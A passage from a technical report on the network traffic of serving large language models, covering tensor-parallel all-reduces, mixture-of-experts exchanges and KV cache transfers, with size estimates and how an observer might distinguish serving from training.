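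For Llama-3.1-8B, $L$ is 32, $h$ is 4,096 and $b$ is 2. The formula predicts 65 all-reduces per pass, and the profiler recorded 65 whether the model ran on two GPUs or four. With 128 tokens in and 128 out, the prompt takes one pass with messages of 1 MiB. The other 127 output tokens take one pass each, with messages of 8 KiB, which makes 8,255 all-reduces in decode. On four GPUs, the volume per GPU is

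$$65 \times 255 \times 8{,}192 \times 1.5 \approx 204\ \text{MB}$$

for the all-reduces, plus 8 MB for the gathers, or roughly 0.2 GB. Across the four GPUs that is more than 0.8 GB, for an answer that leaves the building as about 32 kilobytes of streamed messages at 250 bytes per token.

In Xu and colleagues' test, generating the answer (decode) took 127 times as many communication operations as processing the prompt (prefill), but each phase sent about 68 MB of messages. Their conclusion that decode dominates the communication volume is therefore true of the number of operations but not of the bytes. With a prompt much longer than the answer, prefill would send most of the bytes.

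The counts are solid, but the 0.2 GB is calculated from them, and the traffic measured on the links could be higher. For small messages, many engines skip the two-phase method and have every GPU send its whole message to every other GPU. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, a communication library for decoding, give the traffic as $(t-1)M$ per GPU, which is twice that of the two-phase method on four GPUs and four times on eight. vLLM's own all-reduce, which Xu and colleagues switched off, has such a mode and appears among the operations that Mirzaei and Mitra recorded. Using this mode for the decode steps would raise the total to about 0.3 GB. Some low-latency protocols also attach a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, which doubles the bytes sent.

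The formula gives 12.5 MB for the same request on a four-stage pipeline. This is the total across the three links between stages, so each link carries 4.2 MB, about a fiftieth of what each GPU sends under tensor parallelism. Xu and colleagues also tested two stages of two GPUs each. In that setup, each GPU in the first stage took part in 33 all-reduces per pass, and the first stage sent its activations to the second in halves, which the receiving GPUs put back together.

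### From one request to 64

A production replica rarely runs one request at a time. If 64 such requests decode together, a pass still has 65 all-reduces, but each message grows from 8 KiB to 512 KiB. If all 64 start and finish together and their prompts are processed in a single pass, the GPUs run the same 8,320 all-reduces as for one request, and each GPU sends 13.6 GB. Running the requests one after another would send the same number of bytes but require 64 times as many all-reduces.

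Real requests don't line up like this, and the message size moves with whatever the scheduler has put into the step:

| Contents of the step (Llama-3.1-8B) | Tokens | Size of each all-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request decoding | 1 | 8 KiB |
| 64 requests decoding | 64 | 512 KiB |
| A single 128-token prompt | 128 | 1 MiB |
| 64 requests decoding with 3 drafts each | 256 | 2 MiB |
| 64 requests decoding, with prompts filling a limit of 2,048 tokens | 2,048 | 16 MiB |

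When one long prompt arrives, messages can therefore become 32 times larger from one step to the next, even though the number of requests has hardly changed.

The traffic per token is constant. On four GPUs with the two-phase method, each GPU sends about 0.8 MB for every token the model processes. If a decode step for 64 requests takes 10 milliseconds, that comes to about 5 GB/s. An observer who knew the model and its layout could use a byte counter to estimate the number of tokens processed. This differs from the number of tokens users receive because it includes prompts and rejected drafts. It leaves out any part of a prompt whose keys and values are still cached from an earlier request, since the engine doesn't process that part again. For example, a coding agent that uploads the same 30,000 tokens nine times may cause heavy internal traffic only the first time.

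More load does not always mean larger messages. In *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) replayed 1,000 requests from a production trace. They attribute part of their results to when prompts were processed. With a limit of 32 concurrent requests, new prompts kept joining the decode steps and enlarging them, whereas with a limit of 256, the prompts were finished early and more steps were pure decode. A service that constantly receives new requests might not show this effect.

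### The rhythm of decode steps

Within a step, the all-reduces are almost evenly spaced, because the layers are nearly identical and each has to wait for the previous one. With 65 all-reduces in a 10-millisecond step, one starts about every 150 microseconds. The gap between steps may be slightly different, because the engine uses that time to pick the new tokens and schedule the next batch.

The length of each step is much less regular. While the batch is small, memory bandwidth limits decode, so the batch can grow without slowing the step. Above a certain size, arithmetic becomes the limit and step time rises with the number of tokens. Agrawal and colleagues expected this point at around 200 tokens on A100 GPUs but found it at 500 to 600 when they split the model over more GPUs. Long conversations also slow the steps because there is more cache to read.

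Wang and colleagues measured the effect of load on eight B300 GPUs under tensor parallelism. Their model was a mixture-of-experts model, but the all-reduces work the same way. With their baseline all-reduce, the average time per output token was 3 milliseconds with 16 simultaneous requests and 13.6 with 192, then dropped to about 10 with 256 or more. The traffic cycle on one machine running one model can therefore change in length more than fourfold within a day as load changes. Detecting a 3-millisecond cycle would require reading counters at least every 1.5 milliseconds.

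The share of each step that GPUs spend communicating depends heavily on the hardware and software. In one profiled decode step on the B300s, all-reduces took 1.68 of 14.73 milliseconds, or 11%. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports up to 19% in decode and 49% in prefill, while Mirzaei and Mitra found 30–40% in decode on eight A100s. Even during the all-reduces, the A100s' NVLink connections, rated at 600 GB/s, were never close to full. Throughput leveled off at about 250 GB/s in prefill and 150 GB/s in decode, where the messages are so small that starting and coordinating them takes much of the time.

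Serving software also has trouble overlapping this communication with other work. A decoding layer can't start until the all-reduce before it has finished, and the GPU has little else to do in the meantime. The survey *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (2026) describes opportunities for overlap as fewer and less predictable in serving than in training. It also covers systems such as NanoFlow, which splits a batch into smaller ones so that one can compute while another communicates. With such software, the alternation between computing and communicating may be hard to detect.

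### When one copy spans several servers

Most of this traffic never reaches the scale-out network because operators keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack. Gordić and the vLLM guide both recommend splitting each layer within a server, and placing different layers on different servers only when the model is too large for one server.

In tests by Xu and colleagues with Llama-3.2-3B, going from two GPUs to four in the same server cut the time per output token from 1.17 to 0.86 milliseconds. Going to eight GPUs in two servers raised it to 11.56 milliseconds, although the first token arrived sooner. Bandwidth can't explain the slowdown. The model runs 57 all-reduces per step, each with a 6 KiB message. A 400-gigabit port can send that message in about an eighth of a microsecond, but the slowdown adds nearly 190 microseconds per all-reduce. The cause must be delay in starting and coordinating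 the operations, and some of that delay may come from the older vLLM engine and settings used in the test.

The advice to keep tensor parallelism inside a server does not always hold. In the same study, Llama-2-13B on eight GPUs in two servers took 18 milliseconds per token with tensor parallelism alone, and 103 with four-way tensor parallelism and two pipeline stages. Single requests are the worst case for a pipeline, since only one stage works at a time. But Singhania and colleagues ran batches of 8 and 32 prompts on a supercomputer with four A100s per server, and they also found tensor parallelism across servers faster for long answers. Pipelines between servers did better on the largest prompt-heavy batches.

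What an observer would find on the scale-out network is very different in the two cases. Take Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, on 16 GPUs in four servers, with 32 requests decoding. Each step has 253 all-reduces of 1 MiB. In the method that Singhania and colleagues developed, the GPUs in a server first combine their data locally, so that each is responsible for a quarter of the message. Each GPU then swaps its quarter with the GPU in the same position in one other server, adds what it receives, and repeats this with a second server. Finally the GPUs share the results locally. Only the swaps cross the network:

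$$253 \times 2 \times 256\ \text{KiB} \approx 133\ \text{MB per GPU per step}$$

At 50 milliseconds per step, each GPU sends 2.7 GB/s and receives the same amount. The method's 4-byte flags, described above, would bring the total to about 10.6 GB/s across both directions. That is nearly half of the 22.6 GB/s peak that SAKURAONE's monitoring recorded on its busiest port, so volume alone would not rule out training. Flow records would show fixed pairs of GPUs exchanging equal amounts.

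If the four servers held pipeline stages instead, each stage would send two 1 MiB tensors to the next per step. At the same pace, that is about 42 MB/s, some 250 times less than each server sends under tensor parallelism. The timing would also be uneven, because later stages run out of work and wait when a pass with a long prompt follows a short decode pass. Agrawal and colleagues reported waits of up to 950 milliseconds for Falcon-180B and found that chunked prefill shortens them by making the passes more alike.

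### The same operations in training

In the paper on *RAPID-LLM*, a simulator for both training and inference, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2025) note that inference largely reuses the forward-pass patterns of training. When a serving engine runs 8,192 prompt tokens through Llama-3.1-8B in one step, each all-reduce is 64 MiB. A training run that puts the same number of tokens through the same model in the same number format has all-reduces of the same size, so the size of one message can't distinguish the two.

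Training differs from serving in that it includes a backward pass. In the common form of tensor parallelism, this pass adds two more all-reduces per layer, so a training step has about twice as many as a serving pass and runs through the layers once in each direction. Detecting this difference inside a server would require very detailed telemetry. It is easier to detect in a pipeline across servers, because the backward pass sends gradients from the last stage towards the first, in about the same volume as the activations sent forward. A serving pipeline sends activations forward and returns almost nothing except the chosen tokens. The server with the first stage therefore mostly sends and the one with the last stage mostly receives, which even slow port counters can show. This imbalance is less clear if the servers also exchange other data, or if an operator runs two replicas through the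 same servers in opposite orders.

Message size only partly distinguishes serving from training, because it depends on batch size and on how the model is split across machines. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts messages of 8–16 KiB at every layer in inference with large gradient exchanges after the backward pass in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gradients total 16 GB at two bytes each, about two million times the size of a single-request decode message. This comparison applies to a server handling one request at a time and a training run that keeps a whole model on every machine. A batch of 64 increases the serving messages to 512 KiB, and training runs with tensor parallelism also exchange activations at every layer. Many small messages still suggest decode, since training software normally processes thousands of tokens in each pass.

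Training also repeats the same amount of work in every step, so its message sizes stay fixed and its steps take about the same time. In serving, step times vary with the batch, and if the queue empties, a dense replica stops and its all-reduces stop too. This difference is largest at light and moderate load. When prompts are always waiting, chunked prefill fills every step to the same token limit, so message sizes become constant and step times nearly so. Agrawal and colleagues designed chunked prefill to produce such uniform batches. A saturated serving replica can therefore run almost as steadily as training, though without the backward pass or the exchange of gradients.

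## Traffic of mixture-of-experts models spread over many servers

A dense replica usually keeps its heaviest traffic inside one server, but a large mixture-of-experts model often doesn't. Its experts need a lot of memory, and operators deliberately spread them over many servers, so most of the replica's traffic crosses the scale-out network. A cluster serving such a model can load its network ports as heavily as a training run does.

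### Two exchanges at every layer

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router scores all the experts for each token and picks the best few. DeepSeek-V3, the subject of most published measurements, has 256 experts per layer, of which the router picks 8, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The router chooses again at every layer, so a token's destinations keep changing as it moves through the model (Aleph Alpha, *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, 2025).

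*vExpert* (2026) divides the work of such a layer into four stages:

1. Each GPU runs attention for its own requests.
2. In the dispatch, it sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.
3. Every GPU runs its experts on the tokens it has received.
4. In the combine, the results return to the token's original GPU, which adds them up.

Dispatch and combine are both all-to-all exchanges. Three of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers are dense and the other 58 use experts, so one pass through the model requires 58 × 2 = 116 exchanges.

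The attention stage often causes no traffic. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), every GPU keeps a full copy of the attention weights and handles its own requests, so the GPUs depend on one another only for the experts. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs for two reasons. Each expert gets only a small share of the tokens, so it needs tokens from many GPUs to work efficiently, according to DeepSeek's description of its system, reprinted by Atlas Cloud. Spreading the experts also leaves more memory on each GPU for the KV cache.

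### The size of an exchange

Calabria and colleagues give formulas for the dispatch. Each of $N$ GPUs has $B$ tokens, each token goes to $k$ experts, and its vector has $H$ numbers of $P$ bytes. If the experts are equally popular, each GPU sends every other GPU

$$T_{\text{dispatch}} = \frac{B\,k\,H\,P}{N}$$

bytes, and its total for the layer is

$$T_{\text{egress}} = B\,k\,H\,P\,\frac{N-1}{N}$$

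The missing share, $1/N$, belongs to tokens whose expert is on the same GPU. In a large group, the total hardly depends on $N$, because doubling the number of GPUs halves the size of each message but doubles the number of messages.

The largest of their standard cases resembles DeepSeek-V3, with 128 tokens per GPU, 8 experts per token, vectors of 7,168 numbers at two bytes each, and 96 GPUs:

$$T_{\text{dispatch}} = \frac{128 \times 8 \times 7{,}168 \times 2}{96} \approx 153\ \text{KB}$$

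$$T_{\text{egress}} \approx 95 \times 153\ \text{KB} \approx 14.5\ \text{MB}$$

With eight GPUs per server, 88 of the 95 destinations are in other servers, so about 13.5 MB of this crosses the scale-out network. The combine sends the same amount back. Over 58 layers, each GPU sends

$$58 \times 2 \times 13.5\ \text{MB} \approx 1.56\ \text{GB}$$

per decode step. A 400-gigabit port can carry 50 GB/s in each direction, so the transfers alone need at least 31 milliseconds. If the step takes 50 milliseconds, the longest gap between tokens that interactive services usually accept, each GPU sends an average of 31 GB/s and receives the same amount. That is 62% of the port's capacity. A 100-millisecond step would halve it.

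In a decode example from the same draft, the whole group sends 41 GB/s between servers, or 0.43 GB/s per GPU, about a seventieth of the 31 GB/s above. The example assumes 8 tokens per GPU, 2 experts per token, 61 layers and a 30-millisecond step, and counts only the dispatch. Most of the gap comes from using a batch 16 times smaller and a quarter as many experts per token. Expert parallelism can therefore also leave a port lightly loaded.

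### Smaller numbers and fewer copies

DeepSeek reduces the volume by dispatching tokens as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This halves the dispatch traffic and cuts the total by a quarter, from 31 to 23 GB/s in the worked case. Scaling factors for the 8-bit vectors add about 3% to the dispatch. The combine stays at 16 bits because it needs more accuracy, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses 8 bits for the dispatch and 16 for the combine.

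With these formats, the traffic for each token that the model processes is

$$58 \times 8 \times 7{,}168 \times (1 + 2)\ \text{bytes} \approx 10\ \text{MB}$$

including the small part that stays inside the server. This figure doesn't depend on the batch or the step time, so anyone who knows a deployment's throughput can use it to estimate the traffic.

Software can also remove duplicate copies. If two of a token's experts are in the same server, the sender can transmit one copy over the network and let the receiving server forward it over NVLink. On the way back, the server adds up its experts' results and returns one sum. The saving depends on how often a token's experts share a server. For 8 experts chosen at random, the averages are:

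| GPUs in the group (servers) | Copies of each token sent to other servers | After removing duplicates | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (2) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 32 (4) | 6.0 | 2.7 | 55% |
| 64 (8) | 7.0 | 4.6 | 34% |
| 96 (12) | 7.3 | 5.5 | 25% |
| 144 (18) | 7.6 | 6.2 | 17% |

*fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline. Its communication library sends every copy separately, while DeepSeek's DeepEP removes duplicates when dispatching long prompts. DeepEP was faster in small groups, but its advantage tapered off at 64 GPUs.

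DeepSeek-V3 goes further and restricts which experts the router can choose. Its experts form eight groups, one on each server, and a token can use experts from at most four groups. No token then needs more than four copies on the network. The limit applies to groups, though, so a layout that splits a group over several servers can require more than four copies.

These savings apply mainly to training and prefill. Forwarding over NVLink occupies some of the GPU's processors, and Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek's online service avoids this by sending all expert traffic through the network cards. A token with two experts on different GPUs in one server then crosses the network twice. Traffic between GPUs in the same server may also pass through the ports, which would raise the counts slightly.

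### Deployments

The analyst firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all use disaggregated serving with large expert-parallel groups in production. In DeepSeek's published layout, a prefill group has 32 GPUs in 4 servers, and each GPU holds 9 routed experts plus the shared one. A decode group has 144 GPUs in 18 servers, so each GPU holds only 2 routed experts. Both groups include 32 extra copies of experts to help balance the load.

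The team behind SGLang, another open-source serving engine, reproduced this design on 96 H100 GPUs connected by InfiniBand. It tested prefill on 4 servers and decode on 9, simulating unlimited capacity for the other phase in each test. Decode reached 22,282 tokens per second per server, about five times the rate of the same model on pairs of servers with tensor parallelism. vLLM's developers report 2,200 tokens per second per GPU on H200 servers, also connected by InfiniBand.

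None of these reports includes port measurements, but 10 MB per token gives an estimate of what each GPU sends:

| Decode deployment | GPUs in the group | Output tokens per second per GPU | Estimated traffic sent to other servers per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | 144 | 1,850 | 17 GB/s |
| SGLang on H100s | 72 | 2,785 | 25 GB/s |
| vLLM on H200s | Not stated | 2,200 | Up to 22 GB/s |

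The estimates assume DeepSeek's number formats and leave out rejected draft tokens, which would add to the traffic. They equal a third to a half of the capacity of a 400-gigabit port. Counting both directions, the SGLang figure is about 49 GB/s, more than twice the highest one-minute average that SAKURAONE's monitoring recorded on a port during training. These deployments need a lot of traffic between servers, although serving is commonly assumed to need little.

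In SGLang's prefill test with 4,096-token prompts, each GPU processed about 6,300 tokens per second. At that rate, sending every copy of each token would take 47 GB/s, almost the port's full bandwidth. Removing duplicates reduces this to about 21 GB/s.

The same deployment can send much less traffic when it is handling few requests. Licker and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on 64 H100s with one draft token per request. With 2 requests per GPU, their speeds imply a step of 23 milliseconds and about 1.5 GB/s to other servers. With 32 requests per GPU, the step took 50 milliseconds and the traffic was about 11 GB/s.

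Some 2026 deployments use smaller groups. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* describes serving a 1.6-trillion-weight model on NVIDIA H20 GPUs, with decode groups of 16 or 32 GPUs in two or four servers. In a 16-GPU group, only 8 of a GPU's 15 peers are in another server, compared with 136 of 143 in DeepSeek's 144-GPU group. The 16-GPU group produced 4–20% more tokens per GPU than the 32-GPU group at some loads, but the 32-GPU group had room for more long conversations.

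For prefill, the same service's engineers replaced expert parallelism with tensor parallelism inside each server, because popular experts slowed some GPUs so much that the rest spent too much time waiting. Tensor parallelism moves more bytes, but it moves them over NVLink, so the scale-out network carries only KV cache transfers and the traffic between pipeline stages.

Rack-scale systems go furthest in keeping expert traffic off the scale-out network. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) describes decode on 12 nodes of a single rack, where NVLink connects all the GPUs and carries all the expert exchanges. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, for 32 tokens per GPU, the two exchanges in a layer take 121 microseconds on a 400-gigabit port and 6.7 microseconds at the 900 GB/s available within a rack. If communication were the only limit, each user could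 receive about 1,200 tokens per second instead of 67. Although this is a theoretical ceiling, it gives operators a strong reason to keep expert traffic inside the rack.

### Popular experts and waiting GPUs

The formulas assume that all experts are equally popular, which is rarely true. An exchange isn't complete until every GPU has received all its tokens, so the time depends on the busiest GPU. *PROBE* (2026) approximates the time for one layer as

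$$T_{\text{MoE}} \approx \max_r T_{\text{comp}}^{r} + 2\max_r \frac{V_r}{BW}$$

where $T_{\text{comp}}^{r}$ is the computing time on GPU $r$, $V_r$ is the larger of the amounts it sends and receives, and $BW$ is the network bandwidth. A GPU with a popular expert has more tokens to receive, more to compute and more to send back, and the others wait each time.

In the worked case with 16-bit numbers, an even dispatch takes 0.29 milliseconds at full link speed. If one GPU receives three times the average, the dispatch takes 0.87 milliseconds, and average port utilization over that time is a third. Imbalance can therefore make the cluster look less busy than it is. Much of the imbalance also doesn't show up in port counters, because they add up traffic from all 58 layers, and a GPU with a popular expert in one layer may have unpopular ones in the next.

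Adding GPUs doesn't fix the uneven load. *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations* (2026) points out that if one expert attracts several times the average load, the GPU that holds it stays overloaded wherever the other experts are placed. In the SGLang team's simulations, balance got worse as the group of GPUs grew. The usual remedy is to make extra copies of popular experts and rearrange the rest.

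The best arrangement of experts changes with what users ask, so vLLM records the load on each expert and rearranges the weights at intervals. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, nearly all of them in 14,848 experts, so an expert takes up about 45 MB at 8 bits. Giving every GPU one new expert in each layer would move 2.6 GB per GPU. *Zepp* (2026) warns that such transfers between servers can become the new bottleneck. An observer might also mistake these large, regular transfers for gradient synchronization or a checkpoint. SGLang can load the new weights from the server's own memory or disk instead of over the network.

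Uneven use of experts may be a weak sign of serving rather than training. Developers train these models to use their experts evenly, and vLLM's developers say that real workloads make the use uneven. But successful rebalancing evens out the load, and experts can be used unevenly during training too.

**Groups that keep running when idle.** A dense replica stops when it has no requests, but a GPU in an expert-parallel group must still take part because other GPUs may need its experts. In vLLM, a GPU without requests runs dummy passes to stay synchronized with the rest. vLLM-Ascend's *多节点分布式处理(DeepSeek)*, a Chinese guide to running DeepSeek on Huawei's chips, describes a coordinator that checks every few steps whether all the processors are idle. Until they all are, the whole group keeps exchanging data, even if only one request is active. The number of bytes still falls with demand, but the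 regular exchanges can continue all night, as they would in training.

### Congestion

All-to-all traffic can overload a receiver even when the network has enough capacity overall, because many senders may transmit to one port at once and a queue builds up in the switch. Network engineers call this incast. Cohen, Yallouz and colleagues (2026), in *Incast-Free MoE Rate-Based Scheduling*, found that the common method of having each sender take turns among its destinations makes incast worse. A sender with one large transfer to a popular GPU and nine small transfers to other GPUs at first gives the large one a tenth of its bandwidth. As the small transfers finish, the large one's share rises until it gets all the bandwidth. This happens to all the senders at about the same time, so they all send to the popular GPU at full rate together.

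In their mathematical model, the traffic arriving at the most popular of $N$ receivers grows as

$$\lambda_1(t) \approx N^{t/T}$$

times the link speed, where $T$ is the time a sender needs to transmit all its data. With 128 GPUs, this would already be 11 times the link speed at the halfway point. The model assumes very uneven popularity and no congestion control. Their simulation with real routing data for 128 senders was milder, with balanced traffic in the first half and a rapidly growing queue in the last fifth.

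These queues last less than a millisecond, so ordinary counter readings can't show how they grow and shrink. But switches also count packets marked for congestion and pause requests, and these totals remain after the queue has gone. KV cache transfers and training on the same links can add to the totals, so a high total doesn't show which job caused it.

Link load is also an imperfect measure of progress. Chen, Xin and Abdelmoniem (2026), in *Inference-Aware Congestion Control for Distributed MoE Inference*, describe two exchanges sharing a link, one needed by a GPU that is already waiting and the other by a GPU still computing. Giving the first more bandwidth speeds up the service, although the link is equally full either way. Across five workloads, their method cut the average time per output token by 7–27% compared with HPCC, a congestion control method that considers only the network.

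### Overlap with computation

DeepSeek splits each batch in two to avoid leaving GPUs idle during exchanges. One half computes while the other communicates, and then they swap. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) describes a finer version for decode, which divides attention into two steps and arranges the work as a five-stage pipeline. SGLang and vLLM have adopted the two-batch method, which fills the gaps between bursts so that the traffic looks more continuous.

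Overlap doesn't always speed up decoding. On 64 H200 GPUs with Amazon's network cards, Licker and colleagues found that it raised decode speed from 11.8 to 13.9 tokens per second with 128 requests per GPU, but lowered it from 32.0 to 30.2 with 32 requests. vLLM therefore turns it on only above a minimum batch size. As a result, the same model on the same machines might send separate bursts in the morning, when there are few requests, and a nearly steady flow at midday, when there are many.

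*DeepSeek-V4* combines dispatch, expert computation and combine in one GPU program, so computation can start as soon as the first tokens arrive. Each token-expert pair needs $6hd$ arithmetic operations and $3h$ bytes of traffic, where $h$ is the width of the token's vector and $d$ is the inner width of the expert. The ratio is therefore $2d$ operations per byte, regardless of batch size. If the GPU's computing speed divided by its network bandwidth is below $2d$, all communication can in principle take place during computation, and the gaps between bursts of traffic may disappear.

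### The same exchange in training

Training a mixture-of-experts model requires the same dispatch and combine operations as serving one. *DeepEP*'s documentation recommends one set of routines for both training and prefill, and separate low-latency routines for decode. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* describes a training library that performs the same two operations over the same kinds of links and in the same 8- and 16-bit formats.

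Training and serving also send similar volumes of traffic. Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion operations per token. A GPU that achieves 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for this generation, would process 1,600 tokens per second. If it sends at most four copies of each token, and the backward pass sends as much as the forward pass, it would send up to 16 GB/s. That is slightly less than the estimate for DeepSeek's own decode service. Heavy all-to-all traffic between servers is therefore not evidence of training by itself.

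The backward pass adds two more exchanges per layer, which carry gradients between the same GPUs. It runs through the layers in reverse order, but the layers are so alike that, unlike in a pipeline, the reversal is hard to detect from outside.

The number of exchanges per second is a better clue. The decode group in the worked case makes 116 exchanges in 50 milliseconds, or about 2,300 per second. At the speed assumed above, a training run that processes 4,096 tokens per GPU at a time would make about 90 per second, with much larger messages. To count the decode exchanges, an observer needs a packet tap or counter readings every 0.2 milliseconds. The clue fails for prefill. In SGLang's test with 16,384 tokens per GPU, prefill made about 45 exchanges per second, so a dedicated prefill group looks much more like training than a decode group does.

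Flow records can show a difference between serving and training without such fast measurements. Two decode groups serving the same model, like any two serving replicas, don't need to exchange data with each other. In training, GPUs that hold copies of the same expert in different groups must combine their gradients at every step. This traffic may be small. If a copy of DeepSeek-V3 occupied 1,024 GPUs, its 1.34 TB of gradients would come to 1.3 GB per GPU, or 0.13 GB/s with ten-second steps. That is less than 1% of the estimated expert traffic in training, too little to notice in a port's byte count, but it would connect otherwise separate groups at every step.

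This test cannot distinguish training from serving if the training run uses only one expert-parallel group, because there is no second group to exchange gradients with. The GPUs still combine gradients for the attention weights they all hold, but they already exchange tokens with one another, so the list of connections looks the same as in serving.

Training and serving may be easier to tell apart on rack-scale systems. In both cases, expert exchanges stay on NVLink within each rack, so they don't hide the gradients that a training run covering several racks still has to send between racks.

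## Key-value cache transfers between prefill and decode servers

The KV cache transfers of disaggregated serving have no counterpart in ordinary training, whereas tensor-parallel and expert-parallel exchanges do. A cache can be tens of gigabytes, and it moves one way, from a prefill server to a decode server, which may not otherwise communicate.

### Why operators separate the phases

Chunked prefill shortens the delays that long prompts cause for answers in progress, but doesn't remove them. With separate prefill and decode pools, the decode servers don't have to process long prompts.

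Separation also lets operators size each pool for its own work. A service that summarizes long documents needs a lot of arithmetic for prefill, while one that writes long answers to short questions needs a lot of memory bandwidth for decode. *ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator who runs both phases on shared GPUs ends up buying too much arithmetic capacity or too much memory bandwidth to get enough of the other. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* reports that splitting a single server of eight AMD MI300X GPUs into a prefill group and a decode group gave 2.5 times the throughput within the same latency targets.

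### One transfer, step by step

Licker and colleagues describe the transfer software that the AI search company Perplexity has tested in production. A request goes through these steps:

1. A scheduler picks a prefill server and a decode server, and sends the request to the decode server.
2. The decode server reserves pages (fixed-size blocks) of GPU memory for the cache. It then forwards the request to the prefill server with a list of those pages.
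3. The prefill server runs the prompt through the model in chunks. Each time the GPU finishes the attention part of a layer, it increases a counter in memory. A processor thread watches the counter and starts an RDMA write, which puts that layer's keys and values directly into the reserved pages.
4. After the last chunk, the prefill server sends a small amount of extra data, such as the model's scores for the next token.
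5. The decode server knows how many writes to expect and counts them as they arrive, so the prefill server doesn't send a completion message.
6. When the count is complete, the decode server adds the request to its running batch and carries out the first decode step.

The decode server sends only small messages to the prefill server, mainly the request and regular heartbeats that show both servers are still working. If a user cancels, the decode server cannot reuse the reserved pages until the prefill server confirms it has stopped writing. Otherwise a late write could overwrite another user's cache.

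Licker and colleagues measured the timing with Qwen3-235B on H200 GPUs, four per replica. With a 4,096-token prompt, computing a layer took 2.3 milliseconds and sending its cache took 0.7. In the last chunk of a 128K-token prompt, computing a layer took 34.9 milliseconds and sending that chunk's share of the cache took 1.6. Each layer's transfer therefore ended long before the next layer was ready. A packet tap would record short bursts, one for each layer of each chunk, with gaps that lengthen as the server works through a long prompt. Disaggregation added 46 milliseconds to the time to first token for the shortest prompt and 321 milliseconds, about 2% of the total, for the longest. Licker and colleagues attribute most of this to an extra decode pass in their engine.

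In llm-d, an open-source project that runs vLLM across many servers, the decode server fetches the cache instead. It reads the cache from the prefill server's memory by RDMA, then notifies the prefill server, which frees the memory (Kannan, Schour and colleagues, *Networking for Distributed Inference in llm-d*). The data still flows from prefill to decode, but in one continuous burst after the prompt has been processed, so the whole transfer adds to the time to first token. In the paper's tests with 1 to 8 GB of data, two of the three transfer libraries reached 49.5 GB/s on a 400-gigabit InfiniBand link, or 99% of its capacity.

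Without RDMA, the transfers can become too slow for a usable service. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* reports a time to first token of about 98 seconds over TCP, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds over RDMA. When llm-d's developers forced their software back to TCP under load, 436 of 5,400 requests timed out. Within a data center, an observer should therefore look for KV caches on the RDMA network.

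### The size of the cache

Each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token and every key-value head (one of several parallel parts of the attention block). Ojewale (2026), in *NetKV*, gives the size of the cache as

$$s = 2\, n_{\text{layers}}\, n_{\text{heads}}\, d\, b\, \ell$$

where $n_{\text{heads}}$ is the number of key-value heads, $d$ the length of each vector, $b$ the number of bytes per value and $\ell$ the number of tokens. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and vectors of 128 numbers at two bytes each:

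$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes per token}$$

A 4,096-token prompt produces 1.34 GB, and a 128K-token prompt (131,072 tokens) produces 43 GB.

DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one vector of 576 numbers. With 61 layers, each token takes

$$61 \times 576 \times 2 = 70{,}272\ \text{bytes}$$

or about a fifth as much as in Llama-3-70B, although DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many weights. The number of weights is thus a poor guide to the size of these transfers.

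The transfer times in the table below assume a 400-gigabit port, which sends 50 GB/s. The average rate also depends on how quickly a server processes prompts. The last column assumes that each of the server's eight GPUs performs 400 trillion operations per second, the speed used earlier for training, and that the server processes one new prompt after another.

| Model | Tokens in prompt | Cache | Time on one 400-gigabit port | Average sent per prefill server |
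|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 4,096 | 1.34 GB | 27 ms | 7.2 GB/s |
| Llama-3-70B | 131,072 | 43 GB | 859 ms | 3.4 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 | 0.29 GB | 6 ms | 2.7 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 131,072 | 9.2 GB | 184 ms | 0.6 GB/s |

Longer prompts lower the average because attention computation grows with the square of the prompt length, while the cache grows linearly.

Measurements roughly support these estimates. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, tested two large models with ordinary attention on servers with eight H200 GPUs. For prompts of 8K to 128K tokens, a server produced 2.7 to 7.5 GB of cache per second. The SGLang team's prefill test processed about 50,000 tokens per second per server, which works out to 3.5 GB/s of cache for DeepSeek-V3.

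A server with eight 400-gigabit ports can send 400 GB/s, so all of these averages are below 2% of its capacity. A port may run at full speed for most of a second and then send almost nothing for ten seconds, so a counter read once a minute would show only light traffic. If several GPUs share the replica, each sends its own part of the cache. A 43 GB cache spread over four ports takes about 215 milliseconds to send and appears in flow records as four parallel flows of equal size.

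### When the server sends more than it computes

The averages in the table assume that the prefill server has just processed every token it sends. In long conversations it often hasn't, because it reuses the cache from earlier turns.

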